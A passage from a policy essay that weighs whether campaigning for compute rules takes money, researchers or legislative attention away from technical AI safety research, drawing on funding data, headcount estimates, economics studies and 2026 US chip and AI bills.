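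If that account is right, a grant for compute policy takes little money from technical research but may still delay it, because a grantmaker who spends a month on a chip-tracking proposal can't spend that month on an interpretability lab. Any delay is smaller where a funder has separate teams for the two fields, as Coefficient Giving does, but generalist staff and senior managers still have to divide their time.

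Other donors are also expanding. The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, will go from $60 million in 2025 to $350 million in 2026, and that the OpenAI Foundation will go from nothing to $250 million. Its figures for all listed funders total about $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026. Many of these figures are guesses, and the totals count some money twice when one funder gives through another. Still, a roughly threefold increase in a year makes it hard to argue that policy groups are drawing on a fixed pool of money. The objection is strongest for smaller funds that aren't growing, such as Tallinn's.

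### Whether policy brings in new money

Policy work may also increase the money available for research, since governments can fund it themselves. The clearest example is the UK's Alignment Project, which the AI Security Institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) introduced in July 2025 as a fund of over £15 million for alignment research. By February 2026 it had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The first 60 projects, in eight countries, received about £450,000 on average. Some also get computing power that university researchers couldn't normally afford.

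It's harder to say how much of the £27 million is new to the field. Two of the backers, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, already funded AI safety research and may have given less elsewhere as a result. OpenAI says its contribution complements its internal alignment work, but it may still have spent less on that work than it otherwise would have. Further funding is also uncertain. In February the government promised a second round for summer 2026, but the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* later described a similar programme this year as unlikely, while promising other academic grants.

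Economists have long studied whether government grants to charities reduce private donations. In *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?* (2011), James Andreoni and Abigail Payne followed more than 8,000 charities and found that donations fell by about 75% of the value of a grant, mostly because the charities then put less effort into fundraising. Estimates vary widely with the method. Arjen de Wit and René Bekkers pooled earlier results in *Government Support and Charitable Donations* (2017) and found that an extra dollar of government support, on average, reduced donations by 64 cents in experiments but raised them by 6 cents in studies of real-world data.

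At Andreoni and Payne's rate, a laboratory that wins £1 million from the government loses £750,000 in donations, so it ends up only £250,000 better off. The field as a whole could gain much more, because the donors still have the £750,000 and may give it to a different laboratory. An AI safety foundation seems more likely to do that than a household that gives to a local charity.

In the United States, the main beneficiary would be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests advanced models. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that its budget has been $10 million for three years in a row. The UK institute has almost six times as much, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes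 a bill that would double CAISI's budget. It also reports that the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, offered and then withdrew an amendment for $100 million. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants CAISI to get at least $84 million.

| Budget for the US centre | Per year |
|---|---|
| Actual, fiscal 2024 to 2026 | $10 million |
| Bill that the House science committee approved in June 2026 | $20 million |
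| America First Policy Institute's proposal | $50–100 million |
| Institute for Progress's proposal | at least $84 million |
| Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | $100 million |

The bill would only authorise spending, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money in a separate bill. Part of a larger budget could go directly to technical research. The Institute for Progress suggests that CAISI pay for computing power for alignment teams inside AI companies. In the same set of recommendations, it calls for tighter chip controls and better ways to monitor compute, so at least some advocates support technical research and compute policy together.

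The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, including those on AI chips, shares an appropriations bill with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the research agency that houses CAISI. Both agencies' budgets rose in fiscal 2026, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that lobbied for both. The bureau's rose by 25% to $235 million, and NIST's rose from $1.16 billion to $1.85 billion, including up to $55 million for AI research and measurement.

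CAISI's budget was flat that year, but it had also been flat the year before, so the lack of an increase is weak evidence of displacement. For fiscal 2027, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes $414.2 million for the bureau, an increase nearly 18 times the size of CAISI's current budget. The increase would come out of a capped total of about $81 billion, and the committee describes having to balance competing priorities with limited resources. But the same bill funds NASA and the FBI, so money for chip enforcement is far more likely to come from one of them than from CAISI, a $10 million office for testing AI.

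## Do policy jobs take people who would have done technical research?

Donors can raise a budget within months, but it takes years to train someone who can run a safety research team. So if compute policy work harms technical research, it probably does so more by hiring potential researchers than by using up grants. Nobody appears to have checked what compute policy staff would otherwise have done, so the evidence is indirect.

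### What leaders of the field think is scarce

In February 2026, people invited to the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of work on risks to humanity's survival, answered a survey about priorities. Fifty-nine of them agreed to have their answers published. Respondents could choose up to three of 14 fields as most in need of significantly more resources. The top choices included advocacy, policy and governance, advocacy aimed at companies, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% picked technical safety research, which came tenth.

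The attendees also wrote memos for the meeting, and a common theme was that a shortage of talent, not funding, was limiting progress on AI safety. Berger of Coefficient Giving named both shortages a month later.

People who think talent is scarce can consistently want more of it in policy if they expect the next good person to achieve more there than in a laboratory. In the algebra used earlier, C is then larger than T, so as long as the policy doesn't obstruct research, it is worthwhile even if everyone hired to work on it would otherwise have been a researcher. But "policy and governance" covers far more than compute, so we can't tell from the survey how the respondents would rate a job in chip tracking.

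One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of views, then given them memos by prominent holders of those views. The critic guessed that the group represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. The organisers replied that many people had probably answered before reading the memos. The critic also pointed out that another question, on which risks should get more or less "on the current margin", left unclear whether the total was fixed. Respondents who assumed it would grow could mark every risk up, which isn't possible with a fixed total.

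The question about fields has the same gap, since it covered where to add resources but not where to take them from. A respondent could leave out technical research because it already gets a lot of resources. At least one said they had answered based on which problems were most neglected. The survey is decent evidence that respondents value extra policy work, but weak evidence that they would move researchers into it.

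### How many people do each kind of work

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) gives the most detailed headcount. It estimates that the equivalent of 604 full-time staff at 67 organisations do technical safety research, and 500 at 49 organisations do non-technical work such as policy, advocacy and forecasting. McAleese's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100, so non-technical work seems to have gained more people than technical research between 2022 and 2025.

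Some of that growth comes from better counting. McAleese estimated staff numbers from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and his newer lists include organisations he had missed. The growth rates he fitted to the newer data are closer together, at 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for non-technical staff. These rates are also uncertain, because he assumed that each organisation had always had its present number of staff. One reader noticed that his revisions kept raising the figures for past years and suggested that the current total might be 50–100% too low.

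The non-technical list also includes people whose work has little to do with advanced AI, such as scholars of AI ethics. Its largest entry is the European AI Office, with 50 people. AI companies employ few safety staff. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that the people working on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

McAleese doesn't count compute policy separately. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a tenth of the 500 non-technical staff work on it and half of those would otherwise have done technical research. Technical research would then have lost 25 people, or about 4% of its current staff. Its staff is growing 21% a year, so it adds that many people in about ten weeks.

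The guess could easily be off by a factor of two or three, but the loss still wouldn't be very large. The bigger weakness is that a headcount doesn't account for differences between people. Losing 25 recent graduates would be minor, but losing 25 research leads would leave many projects without anyone to run them.

### What sets the displacement rate for people

A policy hire takes away from technical research only if the person is good at research and would otherwise have done it. Even then, the laboratory that would have employed them can usually hire somebody else, so the loss is the difference between the research they would have done and what the replacement does.

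Suppose a think tank hires ten people for compute policy. Three of them could do technical safety research well, and two of those three would otherwise have done it. The laboratories that would have employed those two hire their second choices instead, who get 70% as much done. Research loses the equivalent of 0.6 of a researcher across the ten hires, so the displacement rate is 0.06 per hire. In the earlier hypothetical starting case, research had a net loss only when the rate exceeded 0.1.

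The rate rises quickly with seniority. If the laboratories can't replace the two researchers at all, it is 0.2. If each of the two would also have supervised three junior researchers who now can't find a supervisor and leave the field, research loses eight people and the rate is 0.8, above the 0.6 at which the policy in the starting case became a mistake overall.

Policy jobs could realistically take supervisors away from technical safety research. Training programmes already bring plenty of young people into the field, but it is short of experienced researchers who can manage and mentor them. Policy has fewer training routes, so policy organisations have a reason to recruit people with technical backgrounds.

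Pay mostly draws people away from policy jobs, because AI companies generally pay machine learning researchers much more than governments and think tanks pay policy analysts. Someone who takes a policy job has therefore usually decided that they would rather do policy, and they may also be better at it. If a researcher is bored by experiments but good at explaining them to officials, their move to policy takes away less research than you would expect from their CV.

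Somebody who turns down a policy job might not go into safety research either. A new machine learning graduate can work in policy, technical safety or capability research, and a commenter on McAleese's analysis estimated that the number of people in capability research grows by 30–40% a year, faster than the number in technical safety. If the person hired for a policy job would otherwise have worked on making models more capable, safety research doesn't lose a researcher.

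The effect on technical research also depends on the kind of compute policy. Unlike setting a reporting threshold, building tools to check how chips are used requires hardware and security engineers, some of whom could do technical safety work instead. The Institute for Progress wants a consortium of government and industry to develop such tools, with test hardware, prize competitions and a fully verifiable data centre. That programme would probably draw a larger share of its staff away from technical research than a campaign for a reporting law would.

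### An institute that switched

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which later drafted the treaty that would cap training runs, is a clear case of technical research giving way to policy work. It had mainly done technical alignment research, but in January 2024 it announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research (MIRI, 2024). Its *2024 Communications Strategy* gives the new objective as convincing the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

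MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that the institute made the change because it had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to stop frontier development for long enough to find another way forward. Late in 2024, a member of its communications team, replying to a post by the forum user Roko, wrote that MIRI had a new Technical Governance Team and was still doing some alignment research, "though much less than before".

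The displacement rate here is about as close to 1 as one is likely to find, at least for the effort that MIRI moved. MIRI switched because it changed its mind about what would work, not because a policy funder outbid a research funder, and a larger research grant would probably not have changed its mind back. It also expected policy to help the remaining research by giving the field more time. In the earlier algebra, MIRI thought that T was low and k was positive.

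Whether the move was a loss depends on what the research was worth. McAleese lists ten people as MIRI's former research staff, less than 2% of his total for technical safety researchers. He classes their subject as agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal reasoner would form beliefs and make decisions. The other organisations he lists under that heading have eight people between them, so MIRI had more than half of the staff in that branch.

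People who expect alignment to come from experiments on existing models will see little loss here, while those who think such experiments can't succeed without better theory will see the near-closure of the field's most important research group. Evidence can't easily settle this disagreement, because theoretical work of this kind may take decades to produce results, if it ever does. MIRI's own low estimate of the research's chances deserves some weight, since its staff knew the work well and had good reason to want it to succeed. Not all ten people should be counted as lost, however. A mathematician who left and continued working on the same problems elsewhere is still doing technical research, and one commenter on MIRI's announcement said that the new work may require quite different skills.

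### What it costs to make scientists change topic

If researchers rarely change direction, policy jobs can't attract many of them in mid-career. The economist Kyle Myers measured how willing scientists are to change topics, using data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest funder of biomedical research. The NIH sometimes sets aside $2–3 million for projects on a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. A scientist who works on a related topic must decide whether the chance of a grant is worth the effort of adapting their research.

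Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used those decisions to estimate how much funding it takes to get scientists to change direction, and concluded that even a small change takes a substantial amount. According to Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, a scientist would expect roughly $4 million to change their research by 30%, which is more than any common type of NIH grant pays. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that closeness to earlier work mattered more than money. Being in the top 1% for similarity to the topic had about 100 times as much effect on a scientist's decision to apply as being at the 80th percentile.

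Myers also checked whether the grants changed what the winners studied. He compared scientists with equally good proposals whose chances of funding differed only because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH wanted. Both effects faded after four or five years.

Moving from interpretability to export controls is surely a bigger change than 30%. On this evidence, few established safety researchers will switch for an ordinary policy grant, and some of those who do will go back. Policy and technical research would then compete mainly for students and recent graduates, who haven't yet specialised.

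However, AI safety researchers may well be easier to move to a new topic than biologists. Many are young, the field is new, and switching doesn't mean giving up specialised lab equipment. Myers also measured how scientists respond to money, while MIRI moved to policy because its beliefs changed. If many researchers came to share MIRI's view of alignment, they could leave technical research quickly, without any financial incentive.

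### What happened to other medical research during COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic tested what happens when many scientists suddenly have a strong reason to change topic. *The impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientific research* (Riccaboni and Verginer, 2022) covers 3.6 million biomedical papers from 2019 and 2020. It sorts about 28,000 subject headings by how often each appeared alongside COVID-19, then compares output before and after January 2020. The number of papers on the most closely related subjects rose about 6.5-fold. The number on unrelated subjects fell by 10–12%, and clinical trial papers on those subjects fell by 24%.

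They also found signs that researchers had redirected existing funding. The number of papers on closely related subjects that credited a grant from before 2019 roughly tripled, although those grants could not have been for COVID-19 research.

Agarwal and Gaule (2021), in *What Drives Innovation?*, counted new clinical trials instead of papers and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. For a while, up to half of new trials were for COVID-19. But the total number rose by 38% in 2020, and according to their summary in IZA World of Labor's *What does Covid-19 research and development response tell about innovation*, trials for other diseases fell by less than 2%.

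These figures give a rough displacement rate, meaning the number of other trials displaced per COVID-19 trial. For every 100 trials that began in 2019, about 138 began in 2020, at least 98 for other diseases and about 40 for COVID-19. If the number for other diseases would otherwise have stayed at 100, the COVID-19 trials displaced fewer than two, a rate below 0.05. If it would otherwise have grown by 5%, they displaced about seven, a rate of roughly 0.18.

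The two studies disagree largely because they measure different things. The 24% fall probably reflects delayed write-ups, suspended trials and journals that fast-tracked COVID-19 papers, which Riccaboni and Verginer acknowledge could exaggerate the displacement. It can't have come from researchers choosing to start COVID-19 trials instead, because most trials published in journals in 2020 must have started before the pandemic. Counting new trials can understate the displacement, because a trial can start and then stall for lack of staff or patients.

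Lockdowns also make the comparison difficult. CLP's *Delays in non-COVID-related research may last years* reports a study led by Northwestern University in which scientists who did no COVID-19 research started 36% fewer new projects in 2020 than in 2019. Those scientists hadn't switched topic, so switching can't be the direct cause. Closed laboratories and disrupted home lives are more likely causes, and would also explain some of the fall in papers on subjects unrelated to COVID-19.

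Agarwal and Gaule's result is the better guide to deliberate choices about what to work on, and it suggests that a research system can take on a huge new task without giving up much of its existing work. But public research institutions ran about 70% of the COVID-19 trials, and they already had doctors, hospitals and established procedures. AI safety doesn't have a comparable reserve of experienced supervisors, so its displacement rate for senior people could be much higher than medicine's.

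### When AI systems do the research

Safety research is becoming less dependent on people, which weakens an assumption behind everything above. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an experiment on a standard alignment problem called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak AI model teaches a stronger one. This is a stand-in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. The score is the share of a performance gap that the training method recovers. At 0%, the stronger model does no better than its weak teacher, and at 100% it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

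Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days improving four promising methods from earlier work and recovered 23% of the gap. Copies of Anthropic's model Claude then worked on the problem for five more days and reached 97%. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, nine copies worked in separate workspaces and shared their findings on a forum. They worked a total of 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour, including training the models they tested.

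The Institute for Progress cites this result as a sign that AI research is becoming automated, and describes the time budgets as similar. They are similar only in calendar days, since two people have just 336 hours between them in a week, even counting sleep. But for someone worried about a shortage of staff, the difference in total hours is the important part of the result. A laboratory can run nine copies of a model for five days at $22 an hour, but it can't hire nine good researchers on those terms.

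The task was also unusually well suited to automation. Anthropic notes that, unlike in most alignment research, a computer could score the results, so the agents could test an idea, see how it did and try again. The models in the experiment were very small by current standards, and The Decoder reports that the gains disappeared in production.

A follow-up, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, answered part of that objection. Claude worked on ten kinds of misbehaviour and closed a substantial part of the gap to perfect performance on each, including 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. The best methods also worked on tests Claude hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones it had practised on. In another comparison, Claude outscored 28 human safety researchers, but Anthropic gives that result less weight because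 the people couldn't test and revise their proposals.

When AI agents make research labour abundant, compute replaces people as the limit on how much research a laboratory can do. For example, a laboratory with enough chips for 100 experiments a month and ten researchers who can each design and analyse five would run 50. If one researcher left for a think tank, it would run 45. With AI agents that could design 1,000 experiments a month, it would run 100, the most its chips allow, and would still run 100 after the researcher left.

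Better agents also get more out of the same chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well 20 models design experiments and draw conclusions from them on eight open-ended AI research tasks. It compared each model with the best attempt by a human expert from a pool of 24. A model that matches the expert's score with half the experimental compute counts as twice as efficient. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

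In the imaginary laboratory, agents twice as efficient as the human researchers would get the results of 200 ordinary experiments from chips that can run 100. Compute would still limit the laboratory's research, and each chip would be worth more to safety research. Campaigners for compute policy use hardly any chips, so their work would compete less and less for the resource that technical research needs most.

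There will probably still be a shortage of people for the parts of research that the agents do worst. *TasteVal* gives each model a fixed problem, so it doesn't test whether the model can choose a problem worth solving. Much alignment research also has no score to maximise, and somebody has to judge whether an apparent success is real. The person who does this is likely to be one of the senior researchers a policy organisation would most like to hire.

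The Institute for Progress reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation of AI research by 2028, and that a simple forecast by the evaluation group METR has AI systems able to do over 99% of the tasks by 2032. If either forecast is right, a graduate who chooses policy over a junior research post in 2026 gives up only a few years of work that AI systems couldn't have done. Those years may still be unusually valuable if the methods people develop in them determine how far anyone can trust the automated research that follows.

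## Does campaigning for compute rules use up public and political attention?

Voters and legislators can follow only so many issues, so a campaign for compute rules might draw their attention away from other work on AI safety. The displacement rate is harder to estimate for attention than for money or staff, because nobody records where attention goes. The best evidence comes from experiments on what people worry about and support, and from the progress of AI bills through the US Congress since late 2025.

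### Does one worry drive out another?

Critics of AI safety campaigns have long argued that talk of human extinction distracts people from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American. Some participants read five news headlines with short opening texts that presented AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

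The extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the 0.12 increase could easily be chance. These ratings should have fallen if worry about catastrophe had come at the expense of worry about immediate harms.

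One result pointed the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference was borderline significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses tested, and it disappeared when they asked 4,800 new participants. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of those would pass the usual 5% test by luck even if none were true.

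The experiments are good evidence that people can take on a new worry about AI without dropping an old one, but they are weaker evidence about campaigns for compute rules. A participant can rate every danger as serious, but a committee chair who schedules a hearing on chips has one fewer day for everything else. Reading five headlines is also very different from living through a campaign that lasts for years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review article, similarly takes the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention are affected.

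A LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, cites the same experiments and recommends assuming that such claims are false unless someone shows otherwise. That is a reasonable default for public opinion, but probably too strong for a legislature with a fixed calendar.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines the distraction claim step by step. One version of the claim is that talk of extinction causes hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. But ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the talk. Anyone who says that compute campaigns distract from research would also need to show that the campaigns caused the attention to chips and that this attention was drawn away from research.

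### How a mild policy can undercut a strong one

People may also support a policy less when they have an easier one to choose. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Fordham universities tested this on climate policy in six experiments, published in 2019. In the first, 201 people imagined they were policymakers. One group could enact a carbon tax of $40 a ton or do nothing, and 70% chose the tax. The other group could also enact a "nudge", a rule that puts households on a renewable electricity plan unless they opt out. They could enact both policies, but only 55% chose the tax.

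Later experiments changed the policies, the participants and the order of the questions. The table shows the main results.

| Experiment | Support for the tax without the nudge, or before it | Support with the nudge available, or after it |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 70% | 55% |
| Tax described as more costly | 45% | 26% |
| Same tax, with an unrelated nudge on retirement saving | 44% | 44% |
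| Graduates of a public policy school | 76% | 59% |
| Final experiment, no extra information | 70% | 60% |
| Final experiment, told that the nudge does little | 70% | 72% |
| Final experiment, told that the tax could pay for cuts in other taxes | 70% | 73% |

More than half of the policy school graduates had worked in roles that involved public policy, so expertise didn't prevent the effect. Support for the tax recovered when participants read a sentence or two explaining how little the nudge would achieve, or that the tax needn't leave people worse off. Neither message significantly reduced support for the nudge.

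The effect also ran in only one direction. Deciding on the tax first left support for the nudge about the same, at roughly 86% in the main climate comparison. The researchers concluded that people are tempted by the hope of solving a problem without paying much, which would explain why a cheap policy weakened support for an expensive one but not the reverse.

Nobody seems to have run the same experiment on AI policy, so applying the results there takes some guesswork. A reporting threshold for compute resembles the nudge, and a worldwide cap on training resembles the tax. If the comparison holds, the results support Dickens's worry that campaigning for weak rules could reduce support for strong ones. They also suggest that campaigners could easily counter this effect by saying plainly how little a reporting rule does by itself.

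Research funding looks more like the nudge than compute policy does. Taxpayers pay for it, but most would never notice, and it doesn't restrict what companies do. If the comparison holds, then contrary to the crowding-out objection, a campaign for research funding could weaken support for compute rules, while a campaign for compute rules would leave support for research funding about the same.

The comparison could fail because the carbon tax would have cost participants money, while a cap on training would mostly cost AI companies, so voters might feel less need for an easier alternative. The retirement nudge, which was aimed at a different problem, had no effect on support for the tax. If voters think of chip controls as China policy and alignment research as AI policy, neither should have much effect on support for the other.

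### How chip rules reached the defence bill

In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, tried to attach the GAIN AI Act to the annual defence authorisation bill. The act would have let American companies buy advanced AI chips before manufacturers could sell them to China. Congress has passed a defence authorisation bill every year for half a century, so members attach measures to it that might never get a separate vote.

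Eastland reports that Nvidia led a lobbying effort, backed by the White House, to remove the act from the bill. Banks has since said that Nvidia spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the act. The final text omitted it, and weeks later the administration let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China in return for 25% of the revenue, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

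Several tech issues were competing for Congress's time that month. Bloomberg Government's *AI Rules, China Exports, Youth Safety Lead Year-End Tech Agenda* (2025) lists chip exports alongside children's online safety and a proposal to override state AI laws. But the chip bill lost because of opposition from a company with a great deal of money at stake and an ally in the White House. The proposal on state laws didn't take its place, since that failed in Congress in 2025 as well.

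Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported in July that lawmakers were moving to put three chip bills into the defence bill. The Chip Security Act would require location checks on exported chips. The AI Overwatch Act, Banks's new bill, would block sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, and would restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries. The Match Act would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China.

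The defence bill then stalled for reasons unrelated to AI. The House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, but a week earlier the Senate had not had enough votes to start debating its own. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that Senate Democrats blocked the debate and their leader, Chuck Schumer, cited President Trump's military action involving Iran and the amount of money in the bill.

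The chip bills gained most of their momentum from a scandal. In late October the *New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials regarded a former executive of a major Nvidia customer in Singapore as a Chinese intelligence asset with close ties to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Huang admitted to an affair with her, resigned, and returned 11 days later after Trump lobbied the board. Republican leaders who had mostly kept quiet a year before now spoke in favour of restrictions.

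On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include the bills in the defence bill. As of early December they weren't yet law, since both chambers still had to pass the final version and Trump had to sign it. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes a Brookings Institution researcher who thinks Trump would have little choice but to sign, because he wants the military spending.

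Safety advocates did campaign for chip rules, but the November spy scandal at one of the world's most valuable companies would have filled the news without them. The campaign therefore didn't draw most of the attention that might have gone elsewhere, so the first step of the distraction argument fails.

Congress has spent significant time on chips. House members questioned Huang in private for nearly 12 hours on 1 December, and the Senate Banking Committee held a televised hearing two days later. Democrats won both chambers in November and have promised more investigations of Nvidia next year. How much this takes away from safety research depends on whether the same people would otherwise have been working on it.

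### Where the research bills went

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It covered safety duties for the largest developers, research, education, cybersecurity and the workforce. As a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The draft's authors therefore split it up, sending 11 bills through the House Science Committee and the main safety provisions elsewhere.

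Saxena dates the House Science Committee's approval to July, but according to the committee's record and press coverage, it approved ten AI bills at a meeting on 25 June and another, on international technical standards, in July. Eight of the ten passed with no votes against. One would establish the federal standards centre, CAISI, in law, and another would give academic researchers access to shared computing power.

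The committee also accepted two amendments to the standards centre's bill by voice vote. One added research on interpretability, and the other directed the centre to study how far AI systems can carry out AI research by themselves. Safety researchers care a great deal about both subjects, and nobody on the committee forced a recorded vote on either.

None of the research bills had reached the House floor by mid-September, and Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". The Nvidia scandal can't have caused the initial delay, because the bills cleared committee about four months before it broke. But it may have prolonged the delay, since leaders have only a few weeks for votes between the election and the new Congress in January.

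The safety duties went into the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. It would require developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations to publish plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside review. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor it. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee.

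Chip rules, safety duties and research money therefore went mostly through separate committees. Senators Banks, Warren and Ricketts led on chips, while Obernolte and Trahan led on safety duties and much of the research package. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, worked on both chips and AI standards. He co-sponsors the Chip Security Act and got the Science Committee to add standards for AI agents to the CAISI bill.

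Competition looks more likely between the FRONTIER Act and the research bills, because they all depend on Obernolte and Trahan. The weeks the two spend negotiating over safety duties can't go toward getting a floor vote for research. But the FRONTIER Act is compute policy only in that it uses a compute threshold to decide whom it covers, and they haven't been negotiating about the threshold.

The separation may not last, because Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January, hasn't ruled out a special House panel on AI. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdiction. Chips and research would compete directly for hearing time on a single panel, though its members would also learn more about both.

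### What lawmakers traded for what

The main bargaining chip in AI legislation has been pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Technology companies want it because they would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. The June draft offered them a three-year freeze on state laws about how developers build AI. In return, large developers would have faced binding safety plans and independent audits every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

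The same draft gave CAISI $300 million over three years. The separate bill that the Science Committee approved would authorise $20 million a year, or $60 million over the same period. Obernolte withdrew an amendment that would have restored the original rate of $100 million a year. Roll Call reports that the committee's chair, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but didn't want the funding level to endanger the bill's progress.

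So the centre had an easier path once it was separated from pre-emption, but with a fifth of the money. It isn't clear that the separation caused the cut, and the figure could still rise. Obernolte said in September that the pieces might be recombined for a vote in December. That would let the research funding pass as part of a bigger bill, but would also make it depend on a fight over state laws. Two hundred and three state lawmakers had already signed a letter against the three-year freeze.

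Democrats made smaller concessions in the Science Committee. The Office of Rep. Lofgren's *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds Passage* complains that Republicans blocked some proposals by threatening to drop the bills those proposals would have amended. It names data centres, community colleges and young people's exposure to AI as the subjects that lost out, but not safety research.

The bargain over state laws became harder to reach in the autumn. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new FRONTIER Act that would leave stronger state laws in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. Her party will control the House in January, so she has less reason to make concessions to win Republican votes.

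Anthropic had meanwhile been showing lawmakers its own draft bill, which *Politico* published on 16 October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge for an order blocking a model, and no other agency could halt one on its own authority. The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting.

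Many safety advocates were furious. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could prevent stronger regulation later. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz) described the draft as an attempt to pass pre-emption in the last weeks of a Republican Congress in exchange for some transparency and little enforcement.

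Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, was kinder, calling the draft "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns. He added that someone who took safety seriously might still want to limit those powers if they didn't trust the president to use them fairly. Anthropic had reason for such distrust, because in June the administration had used export controls to make the company suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

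Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the general approach but promised to revise the section on state laws. In a response quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Cimino says that overriding state laws should come in exchange for a national policy that is stronger overall. He also points out that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that doesn't limit regulation somewhere.

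Hashim's worry is close to what the carbon tax experiments found. A mild law may satisfy people who would otherwise have supported a strong one. This risk comes from settling for weak safety duties, and it would exist even if the law never mentioned compute. In all these negotiations, lawmakers exchanged state powers for federal duties, or softened one chip rule to pass another. There is no clear case of anyone giving up safety research to get a compute rule.

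### Do restrictive proposals cost goodwill?

Campaigning for compute rules could also hurt research even if legislators had time for both. A politician or company willing to support safety research may turn against the whole field after people in it propose restricting AI development. In the algebra used earlier, this would make k negative, because the campaign would reduce researchers' funding or access.

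Even a small loss of goodwill could be expensive. Suppose a bill would provide $100 million a year for safety research and has a 60% chance of passing. If a campaign for a compute cap lowers that chance to 55%, the expected loss is $5 million a year, which is half of CAISI's current budget.

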